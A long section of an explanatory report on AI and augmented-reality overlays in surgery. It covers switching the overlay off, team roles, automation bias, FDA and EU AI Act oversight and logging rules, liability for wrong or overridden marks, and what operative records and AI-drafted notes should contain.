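Anyone in the room should be able to ask for the overlay to be turned off. This follows the rule in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, under which any team member can call the time-out before surgery, and other activity stops as far as patient safety allows. The caller says "overlay off" and gives the reason, such as the outline having moved off the vein. The person at the controls hides the overlay and confirms this aloud. The surgeon then says when she last checked the overlay and what she will rely on instead. If the last good check was 15 minutes ago, she reviews whatever she has cut or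 clipped since then. If the patient is bleeding, she controls the bleeding before anyone tries to repair the system.

The fallback display should be the plain live picture, carried on a cable that bypasses the overlay's computer. Without the overlay, the surgeon can still dissect an exposed duct by eye, but she needs ultrasound or another scan to find a buried tumour. In 2017 the FDA advised surgeons who suspect an error to use imaging during the operation or switch to a method without navigation.

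Sometimes the right fallback is to stop the operation. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* says the aim of gallbladder surgery is safe removal, even if the surgeon has to change the procedure or abandon it. The same reasoning applies to overlays. Before the incision, the surgeon should know how she would finish, or safely stop, if the overlay failed at the worst moment, because otherwise she depends on the system more than she controls it.

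Only the surgeon should decide to switch the overlay back on, and she should say so aloud. It makes sense for switching off to be easier, because restoring a bad overlay could lead her to injure an artery, whereas hiding a good one by mistake delays the operation by a minute or two. After a second unexplained failure, the safest choice is to leave the overlay off for the rest of the operation.

### Who should see the marks?

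In keyhole surgery the whole team can watch the surgeon's picture, so a colleague can notice that an outline has slipped. A headset shows its marks only to the surgeon wearing it, unless the system sends a copy to a monitor. Even the copy does not show how the marks line up with the tissue from her viewpoint, so during a landmark check she has to say what she sees, for example that the outline follows the edge of the bone.

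The best available experiment found that adding a second observer did not significantly reduce errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simplified flight task. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. Participants missed an average of 1.9 of the events and followed 3.3 of the false instructions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs on either measure.

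The pairs in that experiment looked at the same display, including the aid's messages, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. An assistant who watches the plain picture has different information from the surgeon, so she may be less likely to make the same mistake. But she is often as busy as the co-pilot was, holding the camera or pulling tissue aside. Asking her for a separate opinion at each planned pause is probably more realistic than expecting her to watch for errors throughout, but this still needs to be tested in surgery.

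The main objection to a second observer is that it may become unclear who decides. *Evolving surgical teams* warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker may ignore colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results, and it welcomes tools that inform the whole team. But it also favours giving operational information mainly to the core decision-makers, to keep the chain of command clear. One of its authors, Prokar Dasgupta, takes this second view in King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026), saying that human surgeons must remain "the chief decision-makers".

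The conflict is smaller if other team members can call a halt while the surgeon still decides what happens next. A nurse who says that the outline has moved gives the surgeon a reason to check, without taking over the operation. Team members also need different information. The surgeon and assistant need to see both the marks and the plain picture. The anaesthetist and nurses mainly need to know whether the overlay is on, off or faulty, because a failure may prolong the operation or require other equipment.

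If the assistant still disagrees after the surgeon has looked again, and the next step is irreversible, the surgeon should get another kind of evidence or call a colleague before proceeding. She still makes the decision, but she should not use a mark on the screen to settle the disagreement, because the mark itself may be in dispute.

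## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

When an operation goes wrong, the patient usually blames the surgeon first, since she makes the final decision on a disputed mark. The hospital that bought the system and the company that made it may share the blame. Regulators have detailed rules on what a maker must show before selling an overlay, and the European Union has added duties for hospitals that will apply from 2028. The rules on compensation are much less settled. No court seems to have ruled on an injury caused by a mark on a surgeon's screen, so lawyers must reason from cases about other tools.

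### The American rules for a headset display

The FDA (2026) order authorising SportSuite Vision, Stryker's hip-arthroscopy software for the Apple Vision Pro, shows what American law requires of a headset. Stryker used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no close equivalent on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device and sets conditions for it, called special controls. Later makers can enter the class by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already in it, but they must meet the same controls.

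The new class covers AR software on a video see-through headset that displays endoscopic video and medical images during orthopaedic surgery. It is in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk levels. The order lists five risks. A malfunction or user error could lead the surgeon to misplace tissue or an instrument. A malfunction could also injure tissue, delay the picture, prolong the operation or lead to another one. The other three risks are electric shock, interference with other equipment, and infection.

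To address these risks, the maker has to test the accuracy of the whole procedure on a cadaver and test the headset in simulated surgery, with users doing the hardest tasks they would face in an operation. It must measure every compatible headset's latency, distortion, colour, contrast, spatial accuracy and video quality, as well as the effect of room lighting. Usability tests must show that surgeons who follow the instructions can do the surgical tasks accurately. The order sets no maximum latency, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much delay the FDA accepted.

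Stryker says the headset can reduce reliance on traditional monitors, but the FDA still requires them. Other operating-room staff must use traditional monitors while the surgeon wears the headset, and the label must tell hospitals to have one available as a backup, which the surgeon can use if the headset goes dark. The order does not require the backup to have its own cable from the camera, so hospitals should check whether theirs does.

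These controls test whether the headset shows its input promptly and faithfully, not whether the input is right. Headsets in this class can show "contextually relevant information" received from other devices. If another program outlines the wrong piece of bone, a headset that passes every test will show the wrong outline sharply and on time. The table of risks also does not mention over-reliance or inattentional blindness, although usability tests might reveal some of both.

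None of the special controls requires the device to record what it showed. After an injury, an investigator could learn that this model of headset had passed its latency test but have no way to find out what it was showing the surgeon when she cut.

### Software that interprets the picture

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, but it left in software that analyses medical images. A company therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell software that marks tissue in real time in the United States, even if the surgeon makes every decision.

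The closest precedent is software that marks suspected growths during a colonoscopy. The FDA created a class for it in April 2021, when it authorised GI Genius. The special controls for that class require clinical testing, unlike those for SportSuite Vision. The maker must also test the algorithm on its own and measure how much it delays the video and the marks. The label must warn doctors against over-relying on the device. In the trial that supported GI Genius's authorisation, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55% of patients with the software and in 42% without it.

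The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software for radiology takes a similar approach. It recommends testing how well the software performs alone and, in many cases, how well clinicians perform with and without it. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint principles for machine learning in devices, one of which is that developers should focus on how the person and the software perform together. Draft guidance from January 2025 extends the FDA's advice to the whole life of an AI device, including monitoring after sale. Unlike special controls, guidance does not bind manufacturers.

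The contrast has limits, because the evidence the FDA asks for depends on what the maker claims and which regulatory route it uses. For example, the agency cleared TruDi without data from patients. The colonoscopy controls also do not require a record of the marks shown during a particular examination, so a maker could satisfy them and a patient could still be unable to find out what her doctor saw.

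### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices and leaves out mainly those that makers may certify themselves. An overlay that shows a surgeon where a nerve runs would almost certainly count as high-risk, because EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs treatment.

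The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the maker, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state". For an overlay, the safe state would normally be the plain live picture. If switching off the marks also blanked the main screen, the design would be hard to defend.

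Unusually for a law, Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. This demand is modest, and a warning in the manual might meet it, yet physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors in the experiment described earlier. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a full operating list can leave a surgeon little time to check an overlay, and the overlay's maker cannot change that.

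The Act contains a stronger safeguard, but it covers only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, not medical systems. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system after sale. The Act lists minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the maker of a surgical overlay has to work out which events are relevant.

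Suppose a log records only that an overlay ran from 10:42 to 11:30 without a fault. This would help an engineer looking for crashes, but not a patient who wanted to know whether the overlay had coloured her nerve at 11:07. It is debatable whether such a log would satisfy Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* claims that even a log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it.

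The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the organisation that uses the system, which in surgery is normally the hospital. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

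The requirement for authority and support may prove the most useful part. A hospital that names the surgeon as overseer but lets a manager criticise her for switching the overlay off has arguably not given her the authority she needs.

Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for an injury claim, since a patient may need longer than that to learn that a nerve will not recover. The Article 26 duty to tell people about an AI system covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and an overlay regulated only as a medical device is not listed there. Whether a surgeon must mention the overlay before surgery therefore depends mainly on national consent law. Congdon argues that patients deserve full information about AI in their surgery.

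### Which date applies to medical devices

None of these three articles applies to surgical overlays yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which set new dates for when the rules on high-risk systems take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, and from **2 August 2028** to AI in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices. The second date is a year later than before. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give these dates.

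The high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before August 2028 only if their design later changes significantly. An update that enables an overlay to recognise nerves as well as connective tissue might count as such a change, but the Omnibus does not settle this. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these systems may include overlays made for public hospitals.

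Hospitals and makers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which ones it will limit. It can limit Articles 12 and 14, on logging and oversight, but not Article 26. Manufacturers might therefore end up following device law on logs while hospitals keep all their duties under the AI Act.

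A separate reform of the medical-device rules could change more than this. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the Act, where hardly any of the high-risk rules apply directly. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the Commission would instead have to take those rules into account when it wrote more detailed device rules. Lawmakers made this move for machinery in the Omnibus, but not for medical devices.

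Gleiss Lutz concluded in May 2026 that the broad exemption for devices would not happen, but Taylor Wessing expected the device reform to reopen the question. Later events support Taylor Wessing's view. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove requirements that appear in both sets of rules and have the Commission write rules suited to AI devices. They also want hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

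The committee's vote did not change the law. Parliament scheduled a vote of all its members for the session of 14 to 17 December, and it still has to negotiate the final text with the member states' governments. Until they agree on a change, 2 August 2028 remains the date for hospitals and makers to plan for.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. An overlay sold there must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. In England, under NHS safety standards for health software, the maker and the hospital must each assess clinical risks.

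A legal commentary on Mondaq about the first brain operation with live AI marking recommends training on the system's limits and a clear division of responsibility between hospitals and suppliers. This is sensible, but a contract between them settles only which of them ultimately pays and cannot take away a patient's right to sue.

### What surgeons, hospitals and makers owe the patient

Most of the liability rules that apply to AI in surgery are old. Congdon writes that liability is unresolved, which is true of how courts will apply those rules.

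A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the **standard of care** and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same field would have done in the same situation. In England, a surgeon usually meets it if a responsible body of surgeons would have acted as she did, provided their view has a logical basis. Neither the overlay nor its maker sets the standard. A surgeon who meets it is not negligent, even if her decision turns out to be wrong.

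The maker's instructions are still important evidence. For example, a surgeon who relied only on OnPoint's 3D picture to place a screw would have to explain why she ignored the warning against doing so. The standard can also change. If good trials showed that an overlay prevented bile duct injuries and most hospitals adopted it, a surgeon might have to justify refusing to use it. The present evidence is far too limited to support such an argument.

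The **hospital** can be liable for its staff's negligence and for its own. In England, patients normally sue the NHS trust, which answers for the surgeons it employs. In the United States, many surgeons are independent contractors, so the hospital's responsibility for their mistakes depends on the state and the facts. The hospital's own failures may be easier to prove, such as buying an unsuitable system, letting surgeons use it without training or installing an update without telling them. American hospitals must also tell the FDA and the maker within ten working days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death. They normally report serious injuries to the maker.

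The **maker** can be liable for a dangerous design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning, though the law varies by US state. It can often meet its duty to warn by informing the surgeon, who is then expected to inform the patient. Federal approval can block some claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. It had held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally gives no such protection, so a patient injured during surgery with OnPoint or TruDi could usually sue the maker. The law is less settled for De Novo devices such as SportSuite Vision.

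### The new EU rules on defective software

In the EU, a patient's case against a maker is becoming easier. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law that it replaces. Under the new Directive, a maker has to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The Directive explicitly treats software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 law.

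An overlay is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong mark does not automatically make it defective. Software that misses one nerve in ten might pass this test if its label and display make that limit clear. However, courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. A maker that tells surgeons in the manual not to rely on the display, but then advertises it as reassurance, can foresee that they will rely on it.

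Suppose a patient loses the use of a nerve after an operation with an overlay. She knows that the software was on, but the maker holds the test results and perhaps the logs. The Directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets.
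- If the maker does not disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the overlay was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
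- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The one about obvious malfunctions will help claimants least with the most dangerous errors, because a green line in a plausible but wrong place does not look like a malfunction. After August 2028, breaches of the AI Act might help them more, through the presumption about safety rules. A missing off switch fits that presumption well. A missing log fits it less well, because the main purpose of a log is to help people trace what happened.

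A Texas appeals court refused to let Erin Ralph question Acclarent before suing over TruDi. The Directive would not necessarily have helped her, because its disclosure rule is for people who have already brought a claim. But once a case is under way, a maker that withholds evidence it has been ordered to disclose risks a finding that its product was defective.

Makers remain responsible for defects in updates they control. A hospital can take on a maker's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, for instance by retraining an overlay on the hospital's own videos. Free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, which could protect researchers who publish tools such as SurgNavAR.

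National law, rather than the Directive, governs the surgeon's own negligence. Under the Directive, if a defective mark and the surgeon's careless cut together caused the injury, the patient can still recover the full amount from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from the surgeon or the hospital. The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products and it is doubtful whether software alone counts as a product.

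### Following a wrong mark, overriding a correct one

Two patients with the same injury can have quite different legal claims. In one operation, the surgeon cuts a nerve because the overlay placed it 4 mm from its real position. In the other, the overlay marks the nerve correctly, but the surgeon mistakes it for scar tissue and cuts it.

| | The surgeon followed a wrong mark | The surgeon overrode a correct mark |
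|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Would a careful surgeon have checked the mark, or noticed that it was wrong? | Did she have a good reason to reject the mark, and did she check before cutting? |
| Hospital | Did it train her, and did it know of earlier errors? | Had it left her without time to check, or with a system that often gave false alarms? |
| Maker | Was the error a defect, and had it warned of such errors? | Usually not liable, unless false marks or a poor display had taught surgeons to ignore it |
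| Causation | Would she have cut there without the mark? | Would heeding the mark have spared the nerve? |

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) set out the best-known analysis of this problem in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They reasoned that under current American law a doctor who provides standard care is generally safe from liability, whatever the AI recommends, but one who departs from it risks liability if the patient is harmed. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, even when it could improve on standard care.

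This analysis suits a drug dose better than an overlay, because a drug has a standard dose but a particular patient's nerve has no standard location. Both surgeons in the example wanted to spare the nerve, which is standard care, but a court can judge how each of them decided where it was. A surgeon who compared the overlay's mark with a landmark, tested the tissue gently and still got it wrong is in a much better legal position than one who did none of this, whether or not she followed the overlay.

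Although only 32% of warnings in the earlier alarm example were true, a surgeon may still need to check a warning before dismissing it. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the severity of that harm. Thirty seconds of checking is a small burden compared with a 32% chance that the instrument is close to an artery. If the surgeon checked, found good evidence that the warning was false and carried on, her decision could be reasonable even if the patient was harmed.

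Hindsight may hurt a surgeon who overrode a correct mark more than one who followed a wrong mark. If there is a recording, the patient's lawyer can show that the green line was in exactly the right place. The lawyer is less likely to show the dozens of false marks the surgeon rightly ignored that month. For a surgeon who followed a wrong mark, the recording helps explain why she cut where she did, although it also shows how long she took to check. Both cases depend on evidence of what was on the screen.

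### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments suggest that lay people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice to provide standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of her.

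That second result does not fit the prediction that standard care is always the safe choice. Lay people seem to give a doctor some credit for following AI advice, even when the advice is unusual.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing following the AI with overriding it in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. When the AI had detected the bleeding and the radiologist had not, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with about 50% when both had missed it. For cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not significantly reduce how often participants sided with the patient, compared with using no AI.

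Telling participants about the AI's errors changed some of these judgements. When they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, only about half of them sided with the patient in the bleeding case, where the AI had detected the bleed. In the cancer case, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. A surgeon who overrides an overlay may therefore have a stronger defence if the hospital can prove how often the overlay's marks are wrong.

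Most such experiments concern radiology, and none of the scenarios described here involved an overlay in surgery. A radiologist can look at a flagged image again, so jurors may think ignoring the flag was inexcusable. They might be more forgiving of a surgeon who had to act while a patient was bleeding, or less forgiving because she made the cut herself. Participants also judged short written stories on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury.

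The findings still point to an unhealthy incentive. If surgeons believe that a jury will punish them more for rejecting a correct mark than for accepting a false one, some will follow marks they doubt. The AI Act would give them a practical way to disregard an overlay, but it does not protect them from being sued for doing so.

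## What should the record of the operation contain?

A surgeon facing a lawsuit over a mark on the overlay needs evidence of what her screen showed and how she used it. The operative note, her written account of the operation, rarely covers either. A better record would combine a note explaining how she used the overlay, an event log generated automatically by the system, and video both with and without the marks.

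### What operative notes hold now

The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Good Surgical Practice* (2025), which is not a statutory code, lists 18 items for an operative note, including the findings, any complications, the tissue removed and the serial number of any implant. No item covers software, so a surgeon who follows the list after repairing a hernia with Eureka would record the serial number of the mesh but not the version of the program that coloured the tissue around it. She could mention the overlay under "findings" or "problems", but the list does not prompt her to.

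The American rule, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.51*, is shorter. It applies to surgery in hospitals that treat Medicare patients and requires a report on the techniques, the findings and the tissue removed or altered. The surgeon must write or dictate the report immediately after the operation and sign it. Inspectors also expect the report to name anyone else who did a significant part of the surgery. That expectation covers only people, so it doesn't extend to software that labels a duct, however much the software influenced the cut.

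Notes are also unreliable about the steps they do cover. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared notes with video for 279 gallbladder operations at a Tel Aviv hospital. Three experts watched every video twice and judged whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety. By majority verdict, surgeons had achieved it in 207 operations. Surgeons claimed it in their notes for 258, including 59 of the 72 in which the experts judged that it had not been achieved.

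The experts were unanimous about only three-quarters of the operations, so some of those 59 claims are arguable. Dayan and colleagues suggest that surgeons misremember, that worry about lawsuits may encourage them to claim they obtained the view, and that some note templates assume they did. Adding a ready-made sentence about overlays to a template could create the same problem.

Video is usually more complete than written notes, but not for every step. In *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes*, written notes of 15 thyroid operations had a mean completeness score of 47.5, compared with 83.9 for video of the same operations. *Imaging for Quality Control*, a pilot study of bowel cancer surgery, compared new videos with older notes. On freeing and removing the bowel, the videos had adequate information for 73% of the steps assessed and the notes for 36%.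 On control of the blood vessels, the figures were 40% for the videos and 73% for the notes.

Dictating during the operation has similar gaps. In a Dutch study of 79 gallbladder operations, *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report*, surgeons adequately described the dissection around the duct and artery in 61% of live dictations and 32.5% of later notes. But the later notes more often described cutting the duct adequately (100% against 78%), and overall adequacy did not differ significantly. Combining the two methods makes sense because each loses different information.

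### Why "AI assistance used" is not enough

A template entry that says only "AI assistance used" doesn't show whether the overlay affected the surgeon's decisions. The entry would be true if the overlay ran on a second monitor that nobody looked at, if the surgeon moved her cut because of a green line on the overlay, or if she saw that the green line was wrong and ignored it. A lawyer could use the entry to argue either that she relied too much on the software or that she ignored a correct mark.

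The line also leaves out the software's version number. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the software missed an uncoloured nerve or, like Eureka's early 2025 version, was not meant to colour it.

| Layer | What it should hold | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's note | Why she used the overlay, the key steps at which she relied on it, any disagreement with it, how she confirmed the anatomy, and when and why she switched it off | Exactly what was on the screen |
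| Event log | Software version, settings, marks and their confidence, latency, faults, and when the display was on or off | Whether she looked at a mark or believed it |
| Video, raw and as displayed | The tissue without marks, and the picture with the marks drawn on it | Why she acted |

The note can be short because it only needs to cover steps the surgeon cannot easily reverse, such as clipping a duct or cutting into the liver. For each step, she should write how she identified the structure, whether or not she agreed with the overlay. If she had to explain only her disagreements, the note would add to the pressure to follow the overlay. "Overlay on during dissection, not used to identify the duct" is a useful entry if she writes it herself and the template does not supply it.

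The event log has to record why a mark was missing as well as which marks were shown. A nerve may be uncoloured because the display was off, the software did not cover nerves, the score fell below the threshold or the program had crashed. These cases look the same on the screen, but if the surgeon cuts the nerve, different people may be responsible depending on the cause. The EU's AI Act will require logs but lets the maker decide most of what they record, so a hospital should ask for a sample log before it buys a system.

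The record should also state which delay its latency figure measures. A program can easily log its own processing time, but the surgeon experiences the whole delay from camera to screen. If the software takes 60 milliseconds and the cables and monitor add another 50, a log entry of 60 milliseconds leaves out almost half the delay.

### Why keep two videos?

The displayed video shows what the surgeon could see, but the overlay's marks may hide tissue that an investigator needs to examine. They may also lead the investigator to see a nerve where the software drew one. Experts can first outline the nerve on the raw video and then compare their outline with the software's mark.

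The raw video alone would leave out the overlay, which may have shaped the surgeon's decision. In *Surgery is Thinking*, Cahill, MacAonghusa and Nunez Duffourc (2026) argue that surgeons reason with the video, much as people work out an equation on a chalkboard. On this view, AI that alters the picture can become part of how a surgeon reaches a judgement. Even for readers who don't accept the whole theory, a fair review of the surgeon's decision has to include the picture she was using.

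The record should contain both the raw video and the video with the overlay as it appeared during the operation. Keeping only the raw video would save space, but recreating the overlay later would require the exact software version and settings. Even then, the result may differ from what appeared on the day, because the live system may have dropped frames or drawn marks late, and someone may have changed the transparency partway through. The raw video is also needed because nobody can reliably remove an opaque mark to recover the tissue underneath.

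Both videos and the log need the same clock. If the log's clock is 20 seconds behind the videos', the surgeon can appear to have switched the overlay off before a cut that she made with it on.

Even a complete recording cannot show whether the surgeon looked at marks displayed on a second monitor. A recording from an optical see-through headset also cannot show how the marks lined up from her viewpoint, so she has to describe in her note what she saw when she checked a landmark.

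### A worked example

**The following operation is fictional, and the log and note are illustrations.** A surgeon is removing a liver tumour through keyhole incisions. An overlay on her main monitor shows the tumour's outline, which the software positions using a marker stuck to the liver. She wants to remove a 10 mm margin of healthy tissue around the tumour along with it.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
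| 10:02:10 | Session opened. Software 3.2.1. Tumour model from CT scan of 2 September. Raw and displayed video recording. |
| 10:14:32 | Registration accepted. Fit error 1.6 mm. |
| 10:16:05 | Landmark check by surgeon, notch in liver edge: 2.1 mm. Limit 3.0 mm. |
| 10:16:20 | Display on, main monitor. Tumour outline, 60% opacity. |
| 10:38:47 | Marker out of view for 4.2 seconds. Tracking resumed. No fault raised. |
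| 10:45:00 | Display on. Tumour outline shown. Tracking confidence 0.94. Camera-to-screen delay 85 ms. |
| 10:51:08 | Landmark check by surgeon, same notch: 7.4 mm. Limit exceeded. |
| 10:51:15 | Display off, by foot pedal. Plain picture live. |
| 11:48:20 | Session closed. Display not switched on again. |

The matching part of the surgeon's note might read:

> I used the tumour overlay (version 3.2.1) to plan the cut. It matched a notch in the liver edge at 10:16. At about 10:45 I scored a line on the liver surface, following the overlay. At 10:51, before cutting any deeper, I saw that the outline no longer matched the notch and measured it about 7 mm off. I switched the overlay off and did not use it again. Ultrasound at 10:55 showed the tumour 8 mm to the left of the outline, so I scored a new line 10 mm from the tumour and followed that. The first line left a shallow burn on the liver,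 with no bleeding. I think the liver shifted when we lifted it at about 10:40. I have saved the ultrasound images and reported the fault.

If the surgeon had followed the first line, the margin on the left would have been about 2 mm instead of 10 mm. A reader couldn't learn this from the log alone, because it has no record of the ultrasound or of what she scored on the liver. The log also doesn't give the time of the shift, which happened sometime in the 35 minutes between the two landmark checks.

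The videos can narrow that down. An investigator could measure the gap between the outline and the notch minute by minute, and might find that it jumped when the marker came back into view at 10:38. The surgeon scored her first line about six minutes later, so she was already following a displaced outline. The software's confidence was still 0.94 then because it measured how well the camera could see the marker, which had stayed attached to the liver as the liver changed shape.

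The note is the only record that the first line came from the overlay and the second from ultrasound. An entry reading "AI assistance used, no complications" would have been just as true, but would have omitted where each line came from.

### When software writes the record

Hospitals have begun to use software that labels the phases of an operation in the video or drafts the operative note. If a program labels an artery as a vein in the overlay and also labels the video for the draft, the note will contain the same mistake. A reviewer who sees that the overlay and the note agree may then treat the note as confirmation, although both came from one error. Anyone who uses the phase labels to search the recording will also watch the wrong part if the software puts "division of the duct" at the wrong minute.

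Templates add a further risk because they describe how surgeons normally do a step, which may not be how the surgeon did it in this operation. *AI boosts accuracy in surgical reports, outperforming surgeons* (Danford, 2025) describes a system for robotic prostate removal that detects each step in the video and matches it to text written in advance.

Even so, the system's reports were more accurate than the surgeons' own when experts checked both against video of 158 operations. Abhinav Khanna discusses the results in the American College of Surgeons' *Can Operative Reports Be Enhanced with AI Analysis of Surgical Video?* (2025). The table compares these results with those of two other studies that checked both software and surgeons.

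| Study | Errors in the software's account | Errors in the surgeons' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's team, 158 prostate operations | Clinically significant error in 20 reports (12.7%) | Clinically significant error in 43 reports (27.2%) |
| Dayan and colleagues, 279 gallbladder operations | Reported the critical view in 10 of 72 operations without it, and missed it in 63 of 207 with it | Claimed the view in 59 of 72 operations without it, and denied or left it out in 8 of 207 with it |
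| Stueker and colleagues, 15 appendix operations | 15 false inclusions with one model and 23 with another, in about 120 steps | 1 false inclusion in about 120 steps |

Khanna's result is encouraging, but one software report in eight still had an error that mattered. The developers may also have had a commercial interest. Two employees of Theator, which makes this kind of software, co-wrote a summary of the group's earlier work on recognising the steps (Boorjian, Frank and colleagues, 2024).

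The Tel Aviv study tested Theator's platform, which matched the experts' judgment in 206 of 279 operations, the same number as the surgeons' notes. The surgeons claimed the critical view too often, whereas the software mostly erred by missing it. In about half of the operations where the software reported no critical view (63 of 125), the experts judged that the surgeon had achieved it. One likely cause is that the software classifies the view as not achieved if the surgeon does even slight dissection after dividing the duct. If a hospital copied the software's result into the record, the record would wrongly show that many careful surgeons had skipped a safety step.

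*Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* (Stueker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2025) tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, so the error rates are out of date, but the type of error is still relevant. The models made false inclusions, which are statements about things that did not happen. They were weakest on clipping and cutting the duct and artery in gallbladder surgery. Gemini's accounts of that step were always complete but correct only 33% of the time, while GPT-4o's were 93% complete and 7% correct. The models received one frame for every 15 seconds of video, so they could easily miss the moment when the surgeon applied a clip, and they generated plausible text instead.

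Automated reporting is still difficult for newer systems. *Hi-GaTA* (2026), a preprint on a model built for surgical video, calls the task "highly challenging", partly because long recordings give a language model too much uninformative detail.

Some hospitals already use software to draft operative notes. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *AI Surgical Agent Cuts Documentation Time and Reproduces Published Research in Minutes* (2026), software now drafts a note for every case in the school's programme, and surgeons edit and sign it. The median time to a signed note fell from about 26 minutes to less than two. Surgeons made about six edits per case, most often to correct an artery labelled as a vein or the reverse. The university also says the drafts reliably include events that surgeons tend to leave out, such as additional procedures.

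These are the university's own figures, and it has not yet published the full study. The six edits show that surgeons catch errors, but finding out how many they miss would take a separate check against the video. If the two minutes include reading and editing, a surgeon has at most 20 seconds for each correction. That is enough time to fix an obviously wrong label, but not to check a plausible one against the video. Confusing an artery with a vein is a mistake that an overlay might have made during the operation.

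Software should probably draft the sequence of events, while the surgeon herself writes what she divided, how she identified it and whether she relied on the overlay. The record should keep the original draft and her edits, and show which sentences came from the software. None of the studies above tested whether these precautions reduce errors.

### What to tell the next person

Clinical handover often happens before anyone has read the record. The Royal College of Surgeons of England expects the operative note to go with the patient into recovery. In *Operative and High Risk Procedure Reports*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a report or a short progress note before the patient moves to the next level of care, but it counts the operating room and the recovery room as the same level. A recovery nurse in the United States may therefore receive a patient before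 either document is written, and depend on what the surgical team tells her.

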